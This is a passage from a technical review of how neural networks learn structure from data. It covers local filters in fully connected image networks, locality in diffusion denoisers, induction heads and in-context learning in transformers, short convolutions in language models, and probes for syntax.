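| Fully connected, ordinary training | 78.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |
| Fully connected, sparse training | 85.2% | 59.6% | 94.1% |

On CIFAR-10, removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing locality as well lowered it by another seven. The fully connected network did learn some spatial structure from ordinary training. Its filters covered the whole image, but weights for nearby pixels tended to have similar values.

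The last row of the table comes from a training method that Neyshabur calls β-LASSO. In addition to the usual update, each step pushes every weight slightly towards zero and then sets any weight whose magnitude is below a threshold to exactly zero. The method has no information about where pixels are, yet the remaining weights formed local filters. These filters had gaps, which Neyshabur attributes to the similarity of adjacent pixels, because a second pixel right beside the first adds little information.

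The result shows that images and a preference for few connections can together produce locality. Neyshabur also used data augmentation, so the result doesn't test the original photographs alone, and he didn't try to recover weight sharing. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) added a penalty that pulls weights towards common values, and a fully connected network trained with it on heavily augmented CIFAR-10 images learned similar local patterns at different places in the image. The designers had put the preference for shared weights into the training objective.

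### Pruning

Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They did not use data augmentation, because it could have favoured filters that work at every position. After training, they removed the 30% of weights in each layer closest to zero, reset the rest to their values from early in the first training run, and trained again. About 13 such rounds leave 1% of the weights.

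Accuracy rose from less than 9% to more than 12% with 99% of the weights removed. Both scores are low, but well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among the 1,000 classes. A first-layer unit's remaining connections mostly led to pixels close together. In the units with the most connections, positive and negative weights often alternated across a line, as in the edge detectors of a convolutional network, and similar detectors appeared in several places. Removing these units reduced accuracy much faster than removing units with few connections, so the network was using them.

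The structure depended on the amount of data. When Pellegrini and Biroli reduced the training set in steps to 2% of its original size, pruning stopped improving accuracy and the surviving connections looked like a random selection. Even 5% of this dataset is larger than CIFAR-10. They saw a similar change when they replaced the object classes with a less meaningful task. They argue that with little data, random fluctuations in the weights hide the differences that pruning relies on.

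Pruning removes weights by size and ignores pixel positions, so the permutation argument applies to it too. The locality therefore came from the images and the task. But it became visible only after pruning had removed nearly all the connections, and the filters were only partly repeated across the image.

### Synthetic images with sharp edges

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) obtained local, repeated filters without pruning or any penalty on the weights, but they had to design the images. They began with a 28 × 28 grid of Gaussian random numbers in which nearby values were similar, and passed each number through a function that flattens out at high and low values. The stronger the flattening, the closer the pixels come to two values, with sharp edges between light and dark areas.

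The task was to tell two classes of image apart. Correlations between pixels extended about 2.8 pixels in one class and 5.6 in the other, so the second had larger blobs. The statistics were the same everywhere in the image, and opposite borders were joined so that the grid had no edges.

A network with 100 hidden units reached over 98% accuracy. About half the units developed local filters, and the other half developed wave-like patterns across the whole image. To measure how concentrated a filter was, Ingrosso and Goldt calculated

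Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)²

where wᵢ is the weight for pixel i. The result is 1 if a single weight differs from zero and 1/784 if all 784 weights are equal. It rose during training for the local filters and stayed near zero for the waves.

Separate units learned local filters with nearly the same shape, centred at different positions across the image, which is an approximate form of weight sharing. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the filters also closely resembled the kernels of a convolutional network trained on the same data.

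As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images that had no sharp edges but had the same covariances, which measure how each pair of pixels varies together. The network was almost as accurate, but every unit learned a wave-like pattern instead of a local filter. Pairwise correlations were therefore not enough to produce local filters, even though they were strongest between neighbouring pixels. The local filters learned from the original images depended on higher-order statistics, which involve more than two pixel values at a time.

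For example, a pixel that is always +1 or −1 with equal probability has an average square and an average fourth power of 1. A Gaussian pixel with the same mean and variance has an average fourth power of 3, so the two pixels can be distinguished by their average fourth powers but not by their variances.

Ingrosso and Goldt traced the effect in a simplified model with one unit, whose weight vector w changes during training roughly as follows:

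change in w = a·Cw + b·ΔT(w, w, w)

C contains the covariances, and ΔT is the part of the fourth-order statistics that the covariances do not predict. The numbers a and b depend on the state of the unit. For Gaussian images ΔT is zero, and the first term alone makes the weights a combination of a few waves. With sharper images, the second term makes the weights form a local filter. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted that term from the equation, the filter stayed spread out even for sharp images. Larger networks trained on the two kinds of image also had the same error early in training, and their errors diverged at about the time the filters became local.

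The network and the covariances were the same in both conditions, so this experiment isolates higher-order statistics as the cause. Photographs have sharp edges too, but Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that ordinary training on them does not produce convolutional structure. This may be partly because the statistics of photographs vary with position, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. The amount of data may also help to explain it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, while the synthetic experiments used either a new sample at every step or, for images of 20 × 20 pixels, a fixed set of 40 million.

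### How diffusion models denoise

The same question about data and architecture has arisen for image diffusion models. In training, a program adds a random amount of Gaussian noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict the clean picture. To generate a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. For a finite training set, the mathematically best denoiser averages the training pictures, giving more weight to those closest to the noisy input. As the noise decreases, nearly all the weight goes to a single picture, so this denoiser can only reproduce its training set. Trained networks generate new pictures, so they must differ from this denoiser in some useful way.

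Kamb and Ganguli proposed that convolution explains how diffusion models produce new pictures. If a network has to denoise each pixel from a small patch around it, different parts of the output can draw on different training pictures, and the combination is new. They added locality and shift equivariance to the formula for the best denoiser and obtained pictures much like those of a simple convolutional model. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* likewise found that combinations of local denoisers imitate trained networks well. Neither result shows where the locality comes from, because both groups chose their patches to match networks that were already trained.

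### Locality from pixel correlations

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes from the pictures. They measured how much each output pixel changes when one input pixel changes, and called the resulting map a sensitivity field. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar fields, concentrated around the pixel in question. Both resembled the field of the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that uses only weighted sums of the input. Nobody has to train this filter, because it follows from the covariances of the pictures:

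W = U · diag(λᵢ² / (λᵢ² + σ²)) · Uᵀ

The columns of U are the principal components, which are patterns that vary independently of one another across the pictures. The variance along pattern i is λᵢ², and the noise variance is σ². The filter keeps most of a pattern that varies more than the noise and suppresses one that varies less.

For example, two pixels that each have variance 1 and have correlation 0.8 form two patterns, "both brighter" and "one brighter, the other darker", with variances 1.8 and 0.2. If the noise variance is 1, the filter estimates the first pixel as 0.40 times its own noisy value plus 0.24 times its neighbour's. If the noise variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.97 and 0.02. The filter uses the neighbour because the two pixels are correlated, and gives it less weight as the noise decreases. The trained networks' sensitivity fields also shrank as the noise decreased.

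This is compatible with Ingrosso and Goldt's finding that their networks learned no local filters from covariances alone. They looked at the weights of single hidden units, while a sensitivity field describes the whole path from input to output, so a denoiser can behave locally even if none of its parts are local. For example, the Wiener filter for such images adds up waves that each cover the entire picture. The waves reinforce one another near one pixel and largely cancel elsewhere.

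Lukoianov and colleagues then added a faint letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR-10 picture and trained a new U-Net. At low noise levels, the network's sensitivity field took the shape of the W, even though its layers were convolutions. On a set of centred faces, the field was also nonlocal and depended on the pixel's position. It followed correlations between distant parts of the face, such as the two eyes.

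They also used the Wiener filter to choose which input pixels the best-denoiser formula uses, and compared the result with a trained U-Net's output. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and a negative score means the formula predicts the U-Net's output less accurately than always predicting the average would.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best denoiser, without locality | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
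| Square patches (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter alone | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Pixels chosen with the Wiener filter | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net with a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The new method was the best of the formulas, and adding shift equivariance did not improve it. But for digits, it still matched a trained network much less closely than two trained networks matched each other. This suggests that much of what these networks compute does not follow from covariances in this simple way.

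The planted W is strong evidence that data can determine a sensitivity field, because the researchers changed the pictures but kept the architecture. The comparison of architectures is a weaker test of learning from scratch, since the U-Net and the transformer both share weights across positions. In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects picture quality, but say its main role is to capture the locality already present in the data.

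### The same faces, different networks

Levine and Weiss (2026) did the opposite experiment in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 face photographs and generated pictures from the same starting noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, produced new and fairly realistic faces. The version with four shrinking steps mostly copied its training pictures. In the version with two, each output pixel could use only a smaller part of the input, and the faces were badly distorted.

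Two other changes affected the output without changing the area of the input that each output pixel can depend on. Reducing the number of channels (the feature maps that each layer computes) made the faces blurry. Joining opposite borders of the image, instead of surrounding it with zeros, meant that the output no longer depended on position in the image. So neither the statistics of the data nor the size of the area a network can use is enough to predict what it will generate.

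Levine and Weiss also trained fully connected denoisers on the 1,000 faces. A network with hidden layers of 1,000 units copied the training pictures, while networks with 500 and 100 units generated new faces with less detail. A network can therefore generate new faces without convolution. A narrow layer can also prevent copying, because it limits how much information about the input the network can pass on.

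These experiments show that architecture affects the output when the data stay the same. But the generated pictures do not show which input pixels a network used, so the experiments cannot establish that convolution causes the locality that Lukoianov and colleagues measured. The U-Net with two shrinking steps suggests that both findings could be true, with architecture limiting how far from each output pixel a network can draw information and the data determining what it uses within that limit.

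The size of the training set may explain part of the disagreement. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* by Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), convolutional and transformer models trained on two separate sets of 30,000 faces generated similar pictures from the same noise. A formula based only on the mean and covariances of the training data predicted much of the result. When Wang and colleagues divided the pictures so that the two sets had different means or variances, the models agreed much less. With 30,000 faces, shared statistics affected the output more than a change of architecture did, while with 1,000 faces a small change to one architecture determined whether the model copied training faces or generated new ones. The studies also differed in their networks and training, so a direct test would have to vary the number of faces and the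 architecture in the same experiment.

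## Language models that learn to copy earlier patterns

Before the transformer, most neural language models were recurrent. They processed a text one token at a time and passed a summary of everything so far, called the hidden state, from each token to the next. This design favours nearby words, because information from a distant word has to survive every step in between. Some systems for translating or summarising text also had a copying module, which could output a word directly from the input instead of choosing one from a fixed vocabulary. Other networks were designed for few-shot learning, which means learning a task from a handful of examples. According to Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, the first networks that learned from examples in their input, without any change to their weights, had architectures and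 training built for that purpose.

The original transformer has no recurrence, no copying module, and no built-in assumption that the previous token matters most or that a phrase is likely to recur. Trained language models nevertheless contain heads that attend to the previous token and heads that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

### Two heads that complete a pattern

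In the text "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage. Ada", with each word treated as one token, "Lovelace" is a sensible guess for the next word, even for a model that has never processed the name before. A single attention layer usually can't find it. A head in that layer compares a query from the second "Ada" with a key from each earlier token, but the key for "Lovelace" contains only that word and its position, with no information about the word before it.

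In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a circuit in small transformers that solves the problem with two heads in different layers:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds information about that token to the current token's vector. The vector for "Lovelace" now also contains a record of "Ada".
2. In a later layer, an induction head computes its keys from these records. The query from the second "Ada" matches the key at "Lovelace", so the head attends there.
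3. The induction head's value and output matrices turn the vector at "Lovelace" into a higher score for "Lovelace" as the next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, so the circuit is a general rule, not a table of memorised phrases. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of another way to get this behaviour in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In this method, the earlier head finds the first "Ada" and copies its position, and the later head moves that position forward by one.

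Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the two-head account by replacing the heads' attention with idealised patterns. Perfect attention to the previous token repaired 99% of the damage from removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, the textbook rule, based on exact matches, repaired about 65%. Including matches on two tokens in a row, where "A B C … A B" leads to C, repaired another 10%.

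### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers give it a list of random tokens twice in a row. The model can't have memorised the list, so it can only predict the second copy by using the first. The prefix-matching score measures how much attention a head gives to the right place. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, define it in a form equivalent to this:

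score = (1/n) · Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1 to 2n

Here n is the length of the list, and a(i, j) is the attention that position i gives to position j. With n = 50, position 51 holds the same token as position 1, so the score counts its attention to position 2. A head that always puts all its attention on the right position scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

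*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B, a Meta language model with eight billion weights, scored at least 0.3 and some reached 0.98. A high score shows only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the model's score for the token it attends to, and in models with more than 16 layers they found a few heads that attended to the right place but lowered that token's score.

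### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at many points in training to find out whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the use of earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The largest model had 40 layers and 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th token and its loss at the 500th. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token.

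In the models with more than one layer, the difference between the loss at position 50 and the loss at position 500 rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token's probability is typically 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. The change came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 3 billion in the smaller models. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Models with one layer showed none of these changes.

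The new behaviour improved predictions when patterns in the text repeated, but worsened them when they didn't. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that the text repeats, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The circuit therefore works like an inductive bias towards repetition.

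Two interventions support a causal link. First, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. This change replaces the previous-token head, so one layer should be enough for the circuit. One-layer models with the change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The researchers also removed heads from trained models and found that, in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

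Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, and it weakens as the models grow:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with fully connected layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

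The evidence on large models includes no removal experiments and only about 15 snapshots of each training run, so two changes could seem simultaneous when they were not. Other circuits that combine heads from different layers might also form in the same period and account for part of the effect. Some heads that copied random tokens also did more abstract things, which supports a wider role for them. One head in the largest model attended to matching words across English, French and German. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category in a made-up labelling task, where the label depended on whether a line named, say, a month and a fruit or a colour and an animal. These examples make the claim about large models plausible, but they cover only a few tasks.

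### Batch size, context length and repetition

Aoyama and colleagues asked when the heads form and what the text has to contain. They trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text, varying the context size C (the number of tokens in each training sequence) and the batch size B (the number of sequences behind each update of the weights). They also analysed existing models with up to seven billion weights. One formula fitted the number of updates before induction heads appeared:

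updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the numerator is about 574,000 and the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5, or about 205, so the heads should appear after about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, for a total of about 46 million tokens.

The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. Model size made no significant difference, and repeating some of the runs with other random starts gave similar timings. Doubling the context reduces the number of updates by about 35%, but each update covers twice as many tokens, so the model needs about 30% more tokens in total.

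The formula doesn't fit every training recipe. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models with a context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update, or a batch of roughly 128 sequences. The formula gives about 360 updates, or 370 million tokens, well short of the 1 to 3 billion they observed. One possible reason is that the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens.

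With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. Short stretches of text rarely contain the same pair of words twice, so Aoyama and colleagues tested repetition separately, keeping the context size fixed and selecting training text by whether it contained repeated pairs. Fewer repeats led to weaker heads, and no heads formed when only 30% of the sequences contained a repeated pair. The 16-token limit therefore probably comes from ordinary text rather than from transformers. Tom Lieberum, who replicated some of Olsson and colleagues' results, found that models easily learned the same behaviour from synthetic data with a context of only four tokens.

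Aoyama and colleagues then generated text with controlled amounts of repetition and trained 60 models on it. They varied two quantities:

- Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A after the pair A B has occurred.
- Reliability is the probability that B then follows again.

Induction heads formed when reliability (how often B follows a repeated A) was above roughly 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378), where frequency is the share of tokens that are such repeats. If the frequency is 10%, B has to follow about 37% of the time, and if it is 1%, about 89% of the time. Reliability mattered more than the number of repeated pairs. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and the heads formed. With the two values swapped, the share is still 9%, but no heads formed, because a copying rule that is wrong nine times out of ten gives little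 help with prediction.

Repetition alone was not enough for the heads to form. In a further experiment with artificial languages, none formed when each word was independent of the one before it, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although some of these models showed partial copying on other measures. Two properties of natural language, having words that fall into categories and having a few very common words while most are rare, mattered only in borderline cases. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only the language with both properties produced the heads.

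### Three numbers that control the circuit

These experiments show which conditions produce the heads, but not why they appear so abruptly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a case simple enough to answer this mathematically. The input is a list of N item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the model has to output that item's label. For example, after "cat 7, dog 3, fox 9, dog", the answer is 3. In the actual task, the items and labels are random vectors, so the model can't memorise them.

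The model has two attention layers with one head each and an output layer. If each item is a vector of D numbers, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that training changes these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the model. Their argument relies on symmetry, like the shuffling argument for fully connected networks. Rotating all the items the same way leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the average weight change can't favour any direction in the space of item vectors. Only a few simple matrix patterns meet this condition, and training can only adjust 19 multipliers of them.

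When Muşat and colleagues trained the model, three of the 19 multipliers grew much larger than the others, and together they form the induction circuit:

- α makes each label attend to the item just before it.
- β makes the repeated item attend to the label that has a record of that item.
- γ makes the output copy what the second layer has retrieved.

Training only these three numbers and holding the other 16 at zero produced nearly the same learning curve, except that the loss dropped slightly earlier. In this task, three dimensions of the weight space are enough to account for the circuit.

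The three numbers grow in the reverse of the order in which the circuit uses them. Before training, both attention layers average the tokens available to them. The average over the whole list contains the correct label, diluted by everything else, so copying it already reduces the error slightly, and γ grows first. Once the output depends on the second layer, attending to the right label in that layer also reduces the error, and β starts to grow. β can grow because the untrained first layer already leaves a faint trace of each item in the labels. The causal mask limits each token's average to the tokens before it, so of all the labels, an item's own label has the strongest trace of it. When β and γ are both in place, a sharper first layer reduces the error a great deal, and α grows quickly. The improvement is abrupt because each part depends on the others.

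Muşat and colleagues also prove that the time until the circuit forms grows in proportion to N², so doubling the number of pairs makes it about four times as long. Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed to form it, but the two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In ordinary text, a longer context supplies more training tokens per update and more repeated pairs. In the toy task, there is always exactly one pair to find, so a longer list only adds distractors.

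The proofs depend on strong simplifications. All weights start at zero, every update uses the whole distribution of possible inputs, and the layers place their results side by side instead of adding them together. The result about N² also assumes that only the three multipliers can change. However, Muşat and colleagues also trained a more standard two-layer transformer on a similar task, and its weights had the same structure apart from some noise. In its first layer, for instance, the position part of the attention scores consisted mostly of links from each position to the one before.

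### Steady learning behind the sudden change

A sudden change might also come from useful training data arriving suddenly. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, using the four smallest models of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. They estimated how much each training sample affects a head's score. Their method compares the weight change that the sample causes with the change that would raise the score, and corrects for how strongly the weights interact.

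They then retrained the models. Ignoring the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the induction heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had no such effect. The influential samples were full of repetition. Many contained XML or LaTeX, which mark up text with recurring codes, and some were meaningless strings of the same few characters.

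The influential samples were spread evenly over the period that Chen and colleagues studied. When they replaced the influential samples from around the sudden change with others from several hundred updates earlier or later, the replacements also worked. The heads' scores still rose noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in that period. Models ended up with similar scores with or without the influential samples. Chen and colleagues conclude that training progresses steadily towards the circuit, and that repetitive samples speed this up. This fits the toy model of Muşat and colleagues, in which the data never change and the jump comes from how the circuit's parts depend on one another.

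Repetitive text generated by a program also strengthened the induction heads. Chen and colleagues used another language model to describe the patterns in the influential samples and write code that generated more text with those patterns. Adding this text raised the four models' induction scores by 10% to 16%. The largest model's score rose by 10% with patterns from the smallest model's data, but by only 3% with patterns from its own data.

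In-context learning rose and fell with the heads in these experiments. Olsson and colleagues lacked this kind of causal evidence for ordinary training data, but it still comes only from models of at most 160 million weights. It is not conclusive, because repetitive text could also improve the use of context through other parts of the model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

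### From copying to tasks

People who write prompts usually use "in-context learning" to mean that a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations. Copying alone can't do this if the answer isn't in the prompt. Other researchers had found that certain attention heads output a compact code for the task in the prompt, and that adding this code to a model's activity makes it perform the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads, which they call function-vector heads, with induction heads.

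Yin and Steinhardt computed a function-vector score for each attention head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They recorded the head's average output over normal prompts for a task, then inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. But the scores are correlated, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads. Removing induction heads could therefore damage few-shot learning only because some of them also carry task codes. To avoid this confound, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads that ranked high on one score but not on the other.

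Removing the function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy, and the gap between their effect and that of the induction heads widened as models grew. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the pure induction heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads. The result was the opposite for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the benefit of a longer text. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced that benefit more than removing function-vector heads did. Much of the disagreement over whether induction heads drive in-context learning therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for both few-shot accuracy and the benefit of a longer text.

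In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training updates, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never observed a head change in the opposite direction, and they suggest that learning to copy helps models develop the more complex mechanism. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not all of them need to start as induction heads. Suppressing induction heads during training would directly test whether function-vector heads can form without them.

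### Learning from context that fades

A circuit that forms in training may not last. Singh and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by one more character to label. Each kind of character had the same label in every sequence, so a model could either copy the label from a matching example or memorise it in its weights. To find out which they did, Singh and colleagues tested the models on sequences with randomly assigned labels, where only copying works.

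Accuracy on this test first rose, then fell as memorisation took over, even though the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study with the same set-up did not show the decline because it stopped after 500,000 updates, whereas Singh and colleagues continued for up to 50 million. Adding layers did not prevent the decline, but wider models, more kinds of character and a moderately uneven mix of common and rare kinds all slowed it. Penalising large weights worked best and preserved the ability for as long as they trained the models, although too strong a penalty brought the decline back.

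Singh and colleagues suggest that copying and memorisation compete for space in the model's internal vectors. A penalty on the attention layers alone didn't prevent the decline in copying, but a penalty on the fully connected layers, where networks are thought to store much of their memorised information, reduced it. The researchers also suggest that memorisation wins in the end because softmax never gives all the attention to one token, so a copied answer always contains a little of the wrong labels, while a memorised answer can avoid this.

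They did not test large language models, and text differs from their data in ways that favour copying. Text has many rare words, and names or code variables can have a new meaning in each document, so nothing stored in the weights can replace the context. In their task, the labels stored in the weights were always enough.

### What attention contributes

Induction heads are a strong example of relearning by the criteria for it. Researchers can test the copying out of distribution with random tokens, and in small models they have traced the circuit in the weights and removed it. The previous-token head also restores a small part of the locality that recurrence provided, much like the offset heads in vision transformers.

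But designers who removed the copying modules kept a similar mechanism in attention, which already looks up and copies information by matching queries with keys and passing on the values. A fully connected network that learns local filters has no comparable built-in mechanism. In the toy model of Muşat and colleagues, the causal mask even supplied a weak form of the previous-token record before training began. Training then sharpens that record, develops the right comparison and connects the two layers, but only if the text contains enough reliable repetition.

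Comparisons with newer recurrent designs also suggest that attention makes copying easier. These designs, called linear models, replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at every token. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained linear models and transformers with up to eight billion weights. The linear models matched or beat the transformers on standard benchmarks. Yet when the prompt stated a few people's birth years among 500 unrelated tokens, every linear model was worse than the transformers of its size at retrieving one of those years.

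Two further studies found similar results. *Memory by Design* (2026) tested how accurately models predict the second token of a rare pair that appeared earlier in the same text, and attention was more accurate than all the recurrent models. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) trained models with both attention and recurrent layers to recall values from a list. The next token became much easier to read from the model's internal activity after the first attention layer.

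Older designs can outperform attention at some kinds of learning from context. Olsson and colleagues cite a study in which LSTMs, a recurrent design that predates transformers, did better than transformers on synthetic data with hidden states. Attention seems to favour solutions that find and copy particular tokens, which work well for repeated names and phrases.

### Building the first step back in

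Several recent architectures contain the first step of the circuit from the start, in the form of short convolutions over the text. A short convolution adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of the vectors for the last few tokens. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, calls these additions Canon layers and usually has them cover four tokens:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

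Here hₜ is the vector at position t, each w is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. Like an image convolution, the layer has locality and weight sharing. Olsson and colleagues' modified keys were a simpler version that covered two tokens. With such a layer, the vector for "Lovelace" contains information about "Ada" before any attention head has learned to put it there.

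Linear models such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet already use short convolutions. *Test-time regression* (2025) reports that purely recurrent language models get much worse without them, because the convolutions let a layer store each token together with the one before it. It also argues that short convolutions help transformers, since early attention layers no longer have to learn to attend to the previous token. Two recent open models far larger than Allen-Zhu's, Inkling (975 billion weights) and Marin (535 billion), also include short convolutions.

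In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained transformers with and without Canon layers on a trillion tokens. The layers increased the number of weights by at most 0.15%.

| Test | 3 billion weights, without | 3 billion, with | 8 billion, without | 8 billion, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 standard benchmarks | 62.3% | 63.8% | 66.9% | 67.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53.2% | 56.1% | 60.6% | 62.4% |
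| BabiLong (reasoning over facts in long texts) | 42.4% | 49.4% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Just Read Twice (answers from a given text) | 58.1% | 59.8% | 64.7% | 64.8% |

The larger model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's best MMLU score with about 30% fewer training tokens. A transformer can learn to mix neighbouring tokens by itself, so the difference suggests that learning this takes a meaningful amount of training even at this scale. Part of the gain may come from another change, because Allen-Zhu also applied the position code to only a quarter of each head's dimensions in the models with Canon layers. If easier copying were the main benefit, one would expect a larger gain on Just Read Twice, where the answers are in the prompt.

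Results from linear models show that the first step, recording the previous token, is not enough. Once these models had Canon layers, the simplest, gated linear attention, performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet on standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu infers that the more elaborate memory rules of other linear models may do little more than mix neighbouring tokens. But even with Canon layers, linear models remained unreliable on the birth-year test. A short convolution can make the record, but the model still has to find it later in the text, and attention is better at this.

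## Language models that learn sentence structure without parse trees

A sentence is a sequence of words, but its grammar groups the words into phrases and the phrases into larger phrases. In "the dog that can bark will run", the clause "that can bark" belongs to "the dog", and together they form the subject of "will run". Linguists draw this grouping as a parse tree. Induction heads match and copy tokens without using this grouping, so their presence in a language model doesn't show whether the model has learned it.

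Some earlier networks used the parse tree to order their calculations. A tree-structured encoder starts with one vector per word and combines the vectors of two adjoining branches into a vector for the phrase they form. It repeats this until a single vector represents the whole sentence. In the example, it combines "that can bark" with "the dog" before it combines the result with "will run". A tree-structured decoder works in reverse, splitting one vector into two until it reaches single words. These networks need a person or another program to supply a parse tree for every sentence. A transformer gets only the tokens in order, and nothing in its architecture marks where a phrase begins or ends.

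### Two rules for making a question

English speakers turn "the dog will run" into "will the dog run?" by moving the auxiliary verb to the front. Two rules produce this question:

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

The rules also agree on "the dog will chase the cat that can climb", where "will" is both the first auxiliary and the main one. They differ on "the dog that can bark will run". The hierarchical rule gives "will the dog that can bark run?", while the linear rule gives "can the dog that bark will run?", which is ungrammatical. If the rules agree on every training question, a model's answer for a sentence on which they differ shows its inductive bias.

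### Distances between words

A model's internal activity could also encode a sentence's parse tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the tree in ELMo, a recurrent language model, and BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. They used a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from another model's vectors.

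Their probe predicts the distance between two words in a dependency tree, which links each word to the one it depends on. The distance is the number of links on the path between them. In the example, "dog" is one link from "run", although it comes five places earlier. "Can" is three links from "run", by way of "bark" and "dog". The probe consists of one matrix, B, and for words with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ it computes

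predicted distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Squared distances suit trees because the squared lengths of steps at right angles add up. If B places "bark" at (0, 0), "can" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), each link has a squared length of 1, and the squared distance from "can" to "dog" is 2, the number of links between them in the tree.

Hewitt and Manning fitted B to news text with hand-made parses. For each test sentence, they then joined the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted the correct links.

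| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% |
| Linking every word to the next | 48.9% |
| An untrained recurrent layer on top of those word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

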